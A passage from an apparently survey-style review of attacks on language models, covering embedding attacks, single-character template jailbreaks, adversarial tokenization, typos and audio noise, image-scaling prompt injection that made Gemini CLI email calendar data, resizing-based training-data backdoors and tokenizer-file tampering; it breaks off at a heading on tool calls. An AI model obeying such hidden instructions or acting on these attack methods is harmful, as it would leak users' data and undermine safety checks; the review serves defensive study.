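Easley and Farquhar, working separately from the groups above, built their own embedding attack to test a new training method. The attack had full control of the embeddings, and against the ordinary released models it succeeded 95.3% of the time on Gemma 2 9B and 93.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. This is good confirmation of Schwinn and colleagues' general finding, though it does not repeat the single-entry method of Yuan and colleagues.

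Their work also allows a direct comparison between embeddings and text. When a related attack had to end up at real tokens, its success rate on Gemma fell from 95.3% to 57.1%. Easley and Farquhar, however, found that an attacker who controlled only one thirty-second of the vector's entries could defeat the released model, and the older defences they compared, about half the time or more. Coordinated changes to a modest number of entries may therefore be enough, which would be consistent with the derivation.

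Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Schwinn and colleagues also attacked Llama 3 70B, roughly ten times larger than their other targets, and again succeeded every time. But that is one model from 2024, and the 2025 studies included no models above 13 billion parameters, so there is little evidence on larger and newer models.

There is no direct evidence for closed models, since their operators don't normally let outsiders write to the embeddings. An attack would have to work as text instead. Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing their tuned vectors with the nearest real tokens didn't work. Using a compromised Llama 2 to write text attacks worked better, succeeding on 43.6% of unseen requests after 200 attempts at each. They suggest that such attacks might transfer to commercial models but did not test this.

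An outsider may not need to alter embeddings. One baseline in the study by Yuan and colleagues was a text attack that disguises a harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it. This attack requires only a text box, and it averaged 86.87% on the same six models, less than ten points below the altered embeddings.

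## Laboratory experiments on altered text and tokenization

Anyone can send text to a commercial model, but few outsiders can alter its embeddings. Models also constantly receive typing errors, stray spaces and misheard words without any attacker being involved. Altered text can reduce a model's accuracy, so that it answers legitimate questions wrongly, or its safety, so that it answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A model can lose much of its safety while its accuracy barely changes, so a good accuracy score is poor evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

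### One extra space

The clearest example comes from *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes how an error in another experiment added a space to the end of the chat template for Vicuna 7B. The space came after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so it was the last thing the model received before writing its response. With this space added, Vicuna often answered harmful requests.

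To find out how common this was, the researchers gave 14 open-weight models 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with and without the extra space. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot". This test is crude, but it matched the researchers' own judgement on 74 of the 80 answers they read.

| Model | Harmful answers per 100, normal template | Harmful answers per 100, extra space |
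|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 8 | 62 |
| Falcon 7B | 73 | 84 |
| Guanaco 7B | 36 | 100 |
| Llama 7B | 1 | 92 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | 58 |
| MPT 7B | 15 | 21 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco 13B | 12 | 93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1 | 72 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22 | 79 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0 | 37 |

The average rose from 14 to 57, and nine of the models gave at least 37 more harmful answers. Five of those nine (the original Llama and both sizes of Vicuna and Guanaco) share a tokenizer, so the nine results aren't independent. MPT's increase of six could be chance, and Falcon answered most of the requests anyway. Size gave only partial protection, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 went from no harmful answers to 37. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the models people use now.

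The extra space did much less damage to accuracy. Lin and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B on school mathematics problems, and its score dropped only slightly. An operator who checked the model's mathematics after a software update would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Why a space matters

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. In "deny all", for example, the second token is usually " all", including the space. Standalone space tokens are therefore rare and appear in unusual contexts. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through six tokenizers to see what followed these standalone spaces. The next token was a number at least 96% of the time with five of the tokenizers, but only 53% of the time with Falcon's.

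They argue that a lone space makes a number likely to come next, so the model starts a numbered list, and a list that starts with "1." tends to continue as instructions. This fits some of the models well. None of the nine smallest models began an answer with a number under the normal template, but with the extra space Guanaco did so 98% of the time, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%. The list explanation can't be complete, though, because ChatGLM still usually began with letters and the original Llama began with another space, yet both answered most of the harmful requests. The space may work just by making different opening words likely, since a model that doesn't open with a refusal often goes on to answer.

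The best evidence for a cause in the training data comes from Llama 2, which has the same tokenizer as Vicuna but was unaffected. Llama 2 begins every answer with a space, so Lin and colleagues suspected that its training had taught it what to do after one. They trained two copies of Vicuna 7B on the same 1,000 ordinary examples, adding a space to the front of each example for one copy only. When the template contained the extra space, the copy trained with spaces gave 23 harmful answers per 100 and the other gave 99. The protection was narrow, because punctuation marks still led the copy trained with spaces to give harmful answers.

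### Who can write in that position

A user who types a trailing space into an ordinary chat window doesn't reproduce the experiment, because the template adds the assistant's marker after the space.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can put a space wherever they like. Some commercial services also let developers add text at that position. They offer either a text-completion interface, where the developer supplies the whole prompt, or an option to write the first words of the model's reply. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which includes tests of eight leading commercial models, identifies both features as safety risks.

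Lin and colleagues used the second option to test two closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answers with or without the space, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's count fell from 19 to 15 with it. Ten other single characters had more effect, and the most damaging one for each model produced 33 harmful answers from Claude and 58 from GPT-3.5. Choosing the worst of several characters exaggerates the result a little, but chance can't explain Claude's increase from 0 to 33. The researchers conclude that closed models show the same behaviour, which is true of single characters in general but not of the space.

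In all these cases, the person who adds the character is the one who receives the harmful answer. To affect other people, an attacker would need to control a template they use. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same study, suggest that an attacker could intercept requests on their way to the model or edit a template in a public software library. They also point out that an engineer could easily add a space by accident, as their own discovery illustrates, and that nobody would be likely to notice it in a long template. Such an accident would not make the model attack anybody, but it could quietly remove the refusals for every user of the service.

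Larger template errors are also plausible, since developers often document their templates badly. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety with and without the chat template in small models that learned from the outputs of larger ones. Models that had learned in the chat format answered more harmful requests than the original models both with and without the template, but the size of the increase differed between the two. A safety score measured with the correct template may therefore be wrong for a service that uses another one.

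### One word, two splits

A real vocabulary, like the toy one with "deny", allows several splits of the same word. Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". The word has seven letters with six gaps between them, and each gap can be split or not, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 versions. The true number is lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. For a request of 50 characters, the upper limit is 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion.

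In *Adversarial Tokenization*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, first tested whether models still understand text that is split into tokens in unusual ways. They asked three open-weight models 15 multiple-choice questions and sampled 128 splits at each distance from the normal one. Accuracy declined gradually with distance, so a moderately unusual split kept most of the meaning.

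The researchers then searched for splits of harmful requests that made a cooperative answer more likely. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, which scores them from 0 to 1 for relevance and accuracy as well as for not refusing, so it is a stricter test than a list of refusal phrases. Averaged over three models and three collections of requests, the score rose from 0.11 with normal splits to 0.29 with the chosen ones. The effect varied a lot between models. On one collection, Llama 3's score rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while Gemma 2's rose from 0.04 to 0.10. On Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, at least one existing attack that changes the wording did better on every collection.

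Unusual splits also affected the safety classifier Llama Guard, which missed 16% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 3% with normal splits. But the researchers gave Llama Guard the altered tokens directly. If an operator passes text to its screening model instead, that model's tokenizer will split the text normally.

Their explanation is that a model learns language from an enormous amount of text, and enough of the meaning carries over to unusual splits. Safety training uses far less text, so the habit of refusing may not carry over as well. Findings in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) complicate this account. Before instruction training (the stage in which a model learns to answer requests), models seem to take unusual splits for misspellings, imitate them and drift into nonsense. They learn to answer such text fluently during instruction training, which also uses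 relatively little data. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole reason refusals carry over badly, since answering carries over well.

### Why text-only services block chosen splits

A service that accepts only text receives "penguin" as a whole word and splits it in the normal way with its own tokenizer. The search in *Adversarial Tokenization* also needs the model's probabilities for particular answers, which many commercial services don't provide.

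Someone who runs an open-weight model has access to both the tokens and the probabilities, but could also retrain the model to stop refusing. The remaining case is a service that accepts token numbers from its customers. The service could turn the numbers back into text and tokenize it again, but the conversion sometimes loses information. In Llama 3's vocabulary, 309,862 pairs of different tokens decode to the same text.

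An attacker can still cause unusual token splits by entering look-alike or invisible characters in a text box, but canonicalisation removes some of these characters, and the attacker can't choose the split as freely as in the laboratory.

### Unusual splits without an attacker

Developers sometimes remove tokens from a vocabulary to make a model more efficient, or replace the tokenizer so that the model handles another language better. The same text is then split into pieces that were rare or absent in the model's training data. Random splits imitate this kind of accident reasonably well, although a real tokenizer change would affect the same words every time.

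In English, splitting text into tokens at random moderately reduces performance. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks and found that, with random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Some unusual splits improved performance. Llama 3.1 normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When the researchers grouped the digits from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000, its accuracy on ten-digit arithmetic rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

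Altered tokenization lowers performance more in other languages than in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on six benchmarks in 27 languages. Random splits lowered performance by about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. Splitting the text into single characters raised the losses to 41%, 16% and 21%. Llama 3.1's loss from random splits was about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured in English, though the benchmarks differ. Performance fell most in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

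These are losses of accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi note that researchers have shown only in English that choosing how a request is split into tokens affects whether a model refuses it. The effect may be larger in languages where models already handle unusual splits badly, but a model that understands less of a harmful request may also give a less useful answer.

### Typing errors

A typing error changes the text and usually the tokens as well, but the harm depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) added errors to five multilingual benchmarks at rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. At the 10% rate, the performance of Qwen models hardly changed on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% with clean text to about 27% at the 70% rate. A wrong digit or misread word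 early in a calculation can spoil every later step, whereas the relation between two sentences is often clear from the words that survive. Few people make as many errors as the 70% rate represents, so the 10% results are more relevant to ordinary users.

*LANTERN* (2026) reports a steady decline in accuracy on MMLU but no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. The researchers think the difficulty of the questions hides the effect of the errors. A model that is mostly guessing also has little accuracy to lose. The researchers also found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

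*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most such research uses English. People who write Japanese on a computer usually type the sounds and let software convert them into characters. If they accept the wrong conversion, they get a real word with the wrong meaning, which may be harder for a model to detect than a misspelling.

The knowledge and reasoning benchmarks above contain no harmful requests, so they don't test whether typing errors weaken refusals. Random errors are also a mild test, for the same reason that random changes to an embedding have less effect than aligned ones. Small text filters can also misread altered words. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a few typing errors could reverse confident decisions by a compact classification model.

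Lost accuracy can still put people at risk. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared the treatments that models and clinicians chose from patient descriptions, which varied in the patient's gender, the style of language and the format. When the clinical facts stayed the same, changes in gender and style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'. Most of these variations are legitimate ways to describe a patient, not corruption, but they show that a model can make a dangerous mistake even when there is no request it should have refused.

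### Speech and background noise

Voice assistants add another conversion. In many of them, speech-recognition software transcribes the sound and a language model receives only the transcript. Others process the sound directly.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems in simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's staff service and an IT helpdesk. When the caller had a French accent, the systems that rely on transcripts completed about 10 percentage points fewer tasks on average. Coffee-shop noise had an effect of the same size, and the accent and noise together reduced task completion by 19 points. For the systems that process sound directly, the average drop was no more than 5 points, even with both.

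The systems seem most vulnerable to errors in names and codes. Across the seven transcript-based systems, the accuracy of names and codes in the transcript correlated strongly (0.93) with the share of tasks completed. The systems also used different language models, so this doesn't prove that transcription errors caused the failures, but it is easy to see how they could. One wrong letter in a confirmation code hardly affects a transcript's overall error rate, but it prevents the assistant from finding the booking.

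*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI with GPT-5 working in text. GPT-5 completed 85% of the customer-service tasks. The voice systems completed between 31% and 51% with clear speech, and between 26% and 38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions. Most of the gap between text and voice was therefore present even with clear speech, and some of it exists because the text model had time to reason before answering. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) recommends measuring the effect of noise by comparing results on the same task with and without it.

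The kind of noise also matters. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested systems including Grok Voice, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live. They completed 38.7% of calls with clean sound, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television in the background. In the call logs, systems treated the broadcast as the caller's speech and answered it. This resembles indirect prompt injection, although it was accidental and the words were not addressed to the assistant. The testers had switched off noise reduction in one connection and not used it in another, so a carefully configured product may do better.

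Audio models can behave unsafely even when the sound is uncorrupted. A survey, *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), finds that they often accept harmful spoken requests that they refuse in writing. *SpeechJBB* (2026) reports that models comply with some plainly spoken harmful requests, at rates that differ widely between models. These failures come from safety training that doesn't carry over well to speech, so they are weak evidence about the effects of corrupted sound.

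*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how accurately two versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed unsafe conversations. The smaller version's error rate was up to nearly three times that of the larger one, and the researchers suggest that some kinds of unsafe content are inherently harder to transcribe. If so, a text filter that screens transcripts may receive the least reliable ones in the conversations where it is most needed.

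### Rare faults and repeated tries

A laboratory test may use a few hundred requests, whereas a large service can receive millions in a day. Suppose a preprocessing fault corrupts one request in a million, and the service handles 100 million requests a day. Both numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100 failures a day.

A test with 100 requests would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing this fault, so a small test that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence of safety. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 100 requests with the extra space, but if its true rate were 3%, about 1 in 20 such tests would give the same result.

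Whether failures are independent affects their timing but not the average of 100 a day. If they are independent, most days will have between 80 and 120. If instead a faulty template corrupts 1% of requests on one day in every 10,000, the long-run average is still 100 a day, but the service has a million failures on the bad day and none for the next 27 years. An operator who watches for a steady rate of errors would be unprepared for that.

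Repeated tries help attackers here as they did in the embedding experiments. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

About 3,000 tries would raise it to 95%. For a program that sends requests automatically, this may take very little time.

Independence is a strong assumption. At temperature 0, 1,000 identical tries will normally produce the same answer, so they give an attacker no better chance than one try. The 0.1% may also be an average over requests with very different success rates. If one request in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, compared with 63% for an attacker who picks at random for each try.

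Real results vary this much. *Adversarial Tokenization* also tested instructions added to harmless requests, using 440 combinations and 64 answers to each. On the model where chosen splits worked least often, they succeeded 48% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between combinations. If every combination had been equally likely to succeed, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Success rates also vary between ordinary tasks. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, a voice system built on GPT-5.4 met the accuracy standard in 50% of single attempts. If the tasks had been equally difficult, at least one of five independent attempts would have succeeded 97% of the time, but the actual figure was 81%.

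An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the chance of success above 63%. An operator who blocks the account after 50 tries reduces the chance to about 5%, unless the attacker opens another account.

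## Tests on real products with images that change when resized

An attacker can corrupt an image without any access to the model, because software often shrinks large pictures before passing them to the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes how security researchers used this in August 2025 to make an AI assistant email calendar data to an outsider. The picture they uploaded looked harmless at full size, and the instruction inside it became readable only after the software shrank it.

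### Why a smaller copy can show something else

Take a row of eight pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), that has to fit into two. The quickest method is to keep every fourth pixel and drop the rest. If the software keeps the first and the fifth, the other six have no influence on the result. Suppose the row is

20, 200, 200, 200, 20, 200, 200, 200.

Most of the row is light grey, but the shrunken version is 20, 20, which is nearly black. Averaging each group of four gives 155, 155 instead, which is a fair summary of the original.

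In two dimensions, the same method keeps one pixel from every four-by-four block, so 1/16 of the pixels determine the result. If the kept pixel has a value of 20 and the other fifteen have a value of 200, the block shrinks to a single pixel with a value of 20. Averaging would give 189, close to the light grey that a person sees.

With the crude resizing method, the share of pixels that affect the resized image falls with the square of the reduction. It is 1/4 when the software halves the width and height, and 1/64 when it divides them by eight, so larger reductions leave more room for hidden content. The A4 scan in Anthropic's example, described earlier, keeps about three quarters of its pixels, so it has very little room. OpenAI's "low" detail setting for GPT-6 Astra can make the same four-to-one reduction as in the toy row. Whether anyone could exploit that depends on the resizing method,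 because averaging would use every pixel, while the crude method would use only one in 16.

Most software falls between these extremes. Bilinear interpolation blends four neighbouring pixels into each new one, and bicubic interpolation blends sixteen, weighting some more than others. If the software uses the same number of neighbours however much it shrinks the picture, then at an eighth of the original width and height it still ignores 60 of every 64 pixels with the bilinear method and 48 with the bicubic one.

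This distortion is called aliasing. When software samples a fine pattern too sparsely, the pattern turns into a different, coarser one. For example, if a picture has a thin white line every five pixels and the software keeps every fourth pixel, only one in five of the kept pixels falls on a line. The lines that survive were 20 pixels apart in the original instead of five, so the lines in the smaller picture are four times too far apart. Trail of Bits compares this to sampling a patterned ribbon as someone pulls it past. To reproduce a regular pattern, the software has to take more than two samples per repeat, which in this example means samples less than 2.5 pixels apart.

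Aliasing is distortion that can appear when an image is resized, such as ripples on a photograph of a striped shirt. It is usually accidental, but in an image-scaling attack, the attacker arranges the pixels so that the distortion forms a picture or sentence of their choosing.

The flaw is in the resizing code, not in the model. Even a model that describes the smaller picture perfectly will describe something different from the original, and retraining it won't change which pixels the software keeps. Two services that run the same model can differ in how exposed they are if they resize images differently. A better model may be more vulnerable if it is better at reading small or blurred text.

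### From mislabelled pictures to tampered training data

Xiao and colleagues introduced image-scaling attacks at a computer security conference in 2019. Most image classifiers of the time accepted only one size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so almost every photograph had to be shrunk first. *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026), an article on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, retells an example in which a picture looked like sheep to a person, but a cloud image-recognition service described a white wolf.

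A year later, *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (Quiring and Rieck, 2020) used the same trick to hide tampering with training data. An attacker who adds altered pictures to a training set can teach a classifier a hidden fault, but anyone who looks through the pictures may notice the alterations. If the alterations appear only after resizing, the person checking won't see them, but the classifier will still learn from them.

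Quiring and Rieck trained a small classifier on 40,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, which they had enlarged to 256 by 256 so that the software would have to shrink them. They put a black square in the corner of some pictures and gave those pictures a false label. Once they had altered about 5% of the training set, the classifier assigned almost any picture with the square to the category they had chosen, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Hiding the square so that it appeared only after resizing did not reduce the success rate, but it left some odd noise in the corner that a careful inspector might spot.

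In their other experiment, every label stayed correct. For example, they blended a faint image of one particular dog into many pictures of cats, and the classifier learned to classify that dog as a cat. When they used resizing to hide the blending, they found nothing suspicious in the full-size pictures even on close inspection, because the change was spread thinly over the whole picture.

This attack damages the model's weights, so it is a different threat from a corrupted input to a sound model. It also requires more access, because the attacker has to get pictures into the training set and know both the resizing method and the classifier's input size. Quiring and Rieck consider this plausible for an insider or a contractor who trains the model. They used a small classifier and a simple square because they wanted only a first indication of whether the idea works, so their numbers don't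 apply to today's large vision-language models.

Attackers don't always need inside knowledge. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes an attacker who sees only a system's final decisions and searches for images that exploit the resizing code and the model's own weaknesses together. This combined attack defeated most of the defences then available for resizing. Correct resizing code is necessary, but it doesn't protect a model that is easy to fool in other ways.

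Resizing can still be a problem even though many newer models accept pictures of different sizes, because the services built around them often shrink pictures that exceed a maximum size. Since these models read text and follow instructions, a hidden picture can now contain an order, whereas in 2019 it could only make a classifier name the wrong object.

### The tests of August 2025

Trail of Bits reports successful attacks on six systems. Five are Google products: Gemini CLI, which lets people use Google's Gemini models from a text terminal; Vertex AI Studio, a workbench for developers; Gemini's website; Gemini's programming interface; and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The sixth, Genspark, is an AI assistant from another company. These results are good evidence about Google's products in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Trail of Bits says its testing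 showed that the problem is far more widespread, but doesn't name the other products.

The calendar leak took place in Gemini CLI. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, including Google Calendar and email. They uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but the model received a smaller version in which an instruction was readable. Gemini CLI has no preview, so a user could not have seen that version. The model then used Zapier to send calendar data to an address standing in for the attacker's, and the software never asked for confirmation.

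Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size original image, while the model processed a smaller copy. This may be worse than having no preview, since a cautious user who checked the screen would have found nothing wrong.

Trail of Bits describes a leak of personal data in detail only for Gemini CLI. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), reports that the researchers triggered unauthorised use of tools across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark, but does not describe what the tools did. Neither account gives a success rate or the number of attempts for each demonstration.

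Even as a single success, the calendar leak shows that the whole attack, from picture to stolen data, could work in that version with those settings. It can't show how often the attack would work on ordinary users, because the researchers chose the settings, made the picture and uploaded it themselves. For the same reason, it isn't evidence that criminals use the method.

### What the attack depends on

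The picture has to suit the product's resizing method. Nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing each need a different attack, and common software libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits had to work out how each product resized images by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the results. An attacker could do this from their own account. But a picture built for one product may well fail on another, and a routine software update could stop it working by accident.

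The victim, or an automatic process, also has to submit the picture, and the picture has to arrive at its original size. If a messaging service compresses or shrinks it on the way, the carefully placed pixels may be lost.

The assistant then needs tools that can do damage and permission to use them without asking the user. According to Trail of Bits, the default configuration for Zapier's connection to Gemini CLI marked it as trusted, so every call to its tools ran without confirmation. With confirmation switched on, the user would at least have had a chance to notice that the assistant was trying to send an email in response to a question about a picture.

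Finally, the model has to treat words in a picture as an instruction from its user. It might have obeyed the same words as readily if they had been visible, so the calendar leak was an indirect prompt injection that used resizing for concealment.

Hiding the prompt helps an attacker a lot when a person looks at each picture before uploading it, but very little when a program feeds thousands of pictures to a model and nobody looks at them. Attackers also have simpler options. Trail of Bits describes its attack as one of many prompt injections that researchers have demonstrated against AI coding tools, and most of those need only text.

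### Google's response

According to Daily Security Review, a security podcast, Google argued that the attack requires non-default settings, such as automatic approval of tool calls. Trail of Bits say they used a default configuration. They could both be right if they are referring to different defaults. Gemini CLI may ask for confirmation when first installed, but stop asking for Zapier's tools once the user follows Zapier's standard set-up. Google's claim would then be accurate about its own product, but users might still lose confirmations without consciously choosing to.

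Google does not appear to have announced any change to how its products resize images. It has tightened security in Gemini CLI in response to other flaws, and those changes are relevant to what a hidden instruction could do.

The earlier of them came a month before Trail of Bits published its tests. Another security firm, Tracebit, had found that Gemini CLI could send out a user's data by running commands that did not appear in its output. According to SC Media, Google fixed this on July 25, 2025, four weeks after Tracebit reported it. Google said at the time that the tool's security centred on sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and that anyone who chose to work without a sandbox would see a permanent red warning. Tracebit pointed out that the tool ran without a sandbox by default. A sandbox would probably not have stopped the calendar leak, because the data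 left through Zapier, a service that already had permission to read the calendar and send email.

In April 2026, Google changed the mode in which Gemini CLI approves every tool call automatically. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this mode had been ignoring the user's list of permitted tools, so text from a stranger, such as a public bug report, could lead the program to run any command. Version 0.39.1 checks the list even in this mode, so an instruction hidden in a picture could now do less harm if the user keeps the list short. But the calendar leak relied on the separate setting that marked Zapier as trusted, and it isn't clear that the new check affects it.

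### Later tests by other researchers

Two academic groups have since tested pictures of this kind on commercial models. Neither repeated the Trail of Bits experiments.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash through its public API. Their program altered a large picture slightly, sent it to the model and used the answer to choose the next alteration, for up to 50 rounds. They report success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another, but their abstract gives a rate of 84.5%. Their timings are also inconsistent. With the faster method, a successful search took an average of 23.4 rounds and 127 seconds, but they also report about 26 seconds per query, which would allow only about five queries in that time.

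It is also doubtful that resizing caused these successes. Zeeshan and Satti's measure of manipulated decisions counts any unintended classification or response, and it matches their success rate exactly, so any changed answer seems to have counted as a success. They don't report how often the answers changed for unaltered pictures. Their success rate was also similar for all three resizing methods, from 86% to 92%, whereas Trail of Bits found that each method needs a different attack. Noise in the pictures or ordinary variation in the model's answers could account for many of the successes. The study used only 20 pictures and one model, so it adds little evidence that real products are vulnerable.

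Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful experiment in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to work each of 30 short instructions into 10 kinds of busy scene, such as woven cloth and dense leaves, which gave 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. They finished all the pictures before querying any of the four commercial models, so they could not tune the pictures to the models' answers. They showed each model a picture at full size and again after shrinking it, each time asking the model to describe the picture and list any words in it. The attack counted as successful only if the model missed the instruction at full size and found it in the smaller version.

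When the images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the attack succeeded 60.33% of the time on GPT-4o, 57.67% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.67% on Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.33% on Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested an existing image generator, which averaged 41.08%, so much of the effect doesn't depend on their new method. The effect fades quickly when the images are shrunk less.

| Width and height after shrinking | Share of the original number of pixels | Average success |
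|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 | 19.1% | 6.85% |
| 336 | 43.1% | 5.60% |

The lowest figures may be due to chance alone. If a model detects the text 6% of the time at any image size, and its answers at the two sizes are independent, it will miss the text at full size but detect it in the smaller version 0.94 × 0.06 = 5.6% of the time. This matches the figure for 336 pixels. The same calculation gives at most 25%, whatever the detection rate, so it cannot explain the result at 64 pixels.

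Zhao and colleagues themselves shrank the pictures, so they did not test the products' own resizing. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published limits, a 512 by 512 pixel picture would reach the model at full size, where the text is designed to be hard to find. Someone could presumably make larger pictures whose text becomes readable at the sizes these services use, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

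Unlike the toy row of eight pixels, these pictures do not depend on pixels that resizing skips. In a separate trial on 100 pictures, Zhao and colleagues resized by averaging over areas, which should defeat an attack that relies on ignored pixels, but the success rate fell only from 68% to 67%. The text must therefore be in the broad pattern of light and dark, which averaging preserves. Some people might notice it by squinting or stepping back from the screen, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it is invisible to humans. Averaging can thus remove aliasing, but it does not stop every attack that uses an image whose apparent content depends on its size.

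A model can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages and had agents, programs in which a model clicks and types by itself, navigate them. The agent built on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for the baseline. But it took an action that served the attacker in only 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for the baseline. For GPT-4o, harmful actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. If each figure comes from the 300 pictures, these are increases from 7 cases to 12 and from 5 to 11, which could be due to chance. Even if the increase is real, 4% is too low for reliable control of an agent, though it could still matter to an attacker who can reach thousands of agents with little effort.

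### Similar effects in sound

Audio software can cause aliasing too. Recordings often have 48,000 samples per second, while speech-recognition software commonly works with 16,000. If a program converts a recording by keeping only every third sample, a 17,000-hertz tone, which many adults can't hear, becomes an easily audible 1,000-hertz tone. A properly written converter prevents this by removing the high frequencies first.

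In principle, a recording could therefore contain speech that a voice assistant detects but a person doesn't hear. There is little evidence that this works on real products. The abstract for the Black Hat talk lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that attackers could use for prompt injection, but it names no voice product and gives no results. When Trail of Bits published its image tests a few months earlier, it described voice systems as a subject for future work.

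## Vulnerability reports on model files and serving software

The code that shrinks an image belongs to whoever runs the service, but much of the other software that prepares inputs comes with the model, in files that few people read. Security researchers have shown that editing one line of such a file can change what a model receives or what it appears to answer. They have also found a serious memory flaw in the part of a popular model-running program that accepts embeddings from users. However, many of the attackers who could exploit these weaknesses could instead send the victim a virus.

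### What a model package contains

A language model's weights usually come with a configuration file that gives the number and size of the layers, a tokenizer file that contains the vocabulary, and a chat template. Some models with an unusual design also come with Python code. GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, stores the weights, vocabulary and template in one file.

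Some of these parts can run code on the user's machine. Many developers store weights with pickle, a Python tool for saving data, and Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that a pickle file can run code when somebody loads it. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers. According to Hive Security, a security blog, Python code from a model's repository runs only if the user turns on a setting that trusts it. The tokenizer file contains no program and the template only a very limited one, but together they determine every token number the model receives from a text prompt.

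### How "deny" can become "allow"

In BERT's vocabulary, "deny" has the number 9772 and "allow" has 3499. NVIDIA's researchers changed the number for "deny" to 3499, so that the two words shared it. "Deny all unauthorized users" then became 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102, which is also what "allow all unauthorized users" produces. The weights were intact, but no safety training could have helped, because the model received the same input for both sentences.

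Common tokenizer software accepts such a file because it doesn't check that each number belongs to only one string. The edit also makes it unpredictable which of the two words 3499 will turn back into.

NVIDIA's example shows the numbers changing but doesn't include a model acting on them. The edit would also affect every sentence containing the word, so an operator who tried a few requests about denying access would probably notice that something was badly wrong. In tokenizers that attach a space to the following word, "deny" has one entry for the start of a text and another for the middle of a sentence, so changing one would leave the other working.

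To make the edit, an attacker needs write access to the online repository or to the copy the software keeps on the user's disk. NVIDIA expects attackers to combine the edit with an earlier break-in, such as one that lets them alter files while a company is assembling its software.

Mistakes can damage a tokenizer too. *When Tokenizers Drift*, from another security vendor, Trend Micro, warns that the same text may use two or three times as many tokens after a bug or an unchecked change to the tokenizer file. This raises the bill and leaves less room for the rest of the prompt, so long instructions that used to fit may no longer fit.

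### Altered tool calls

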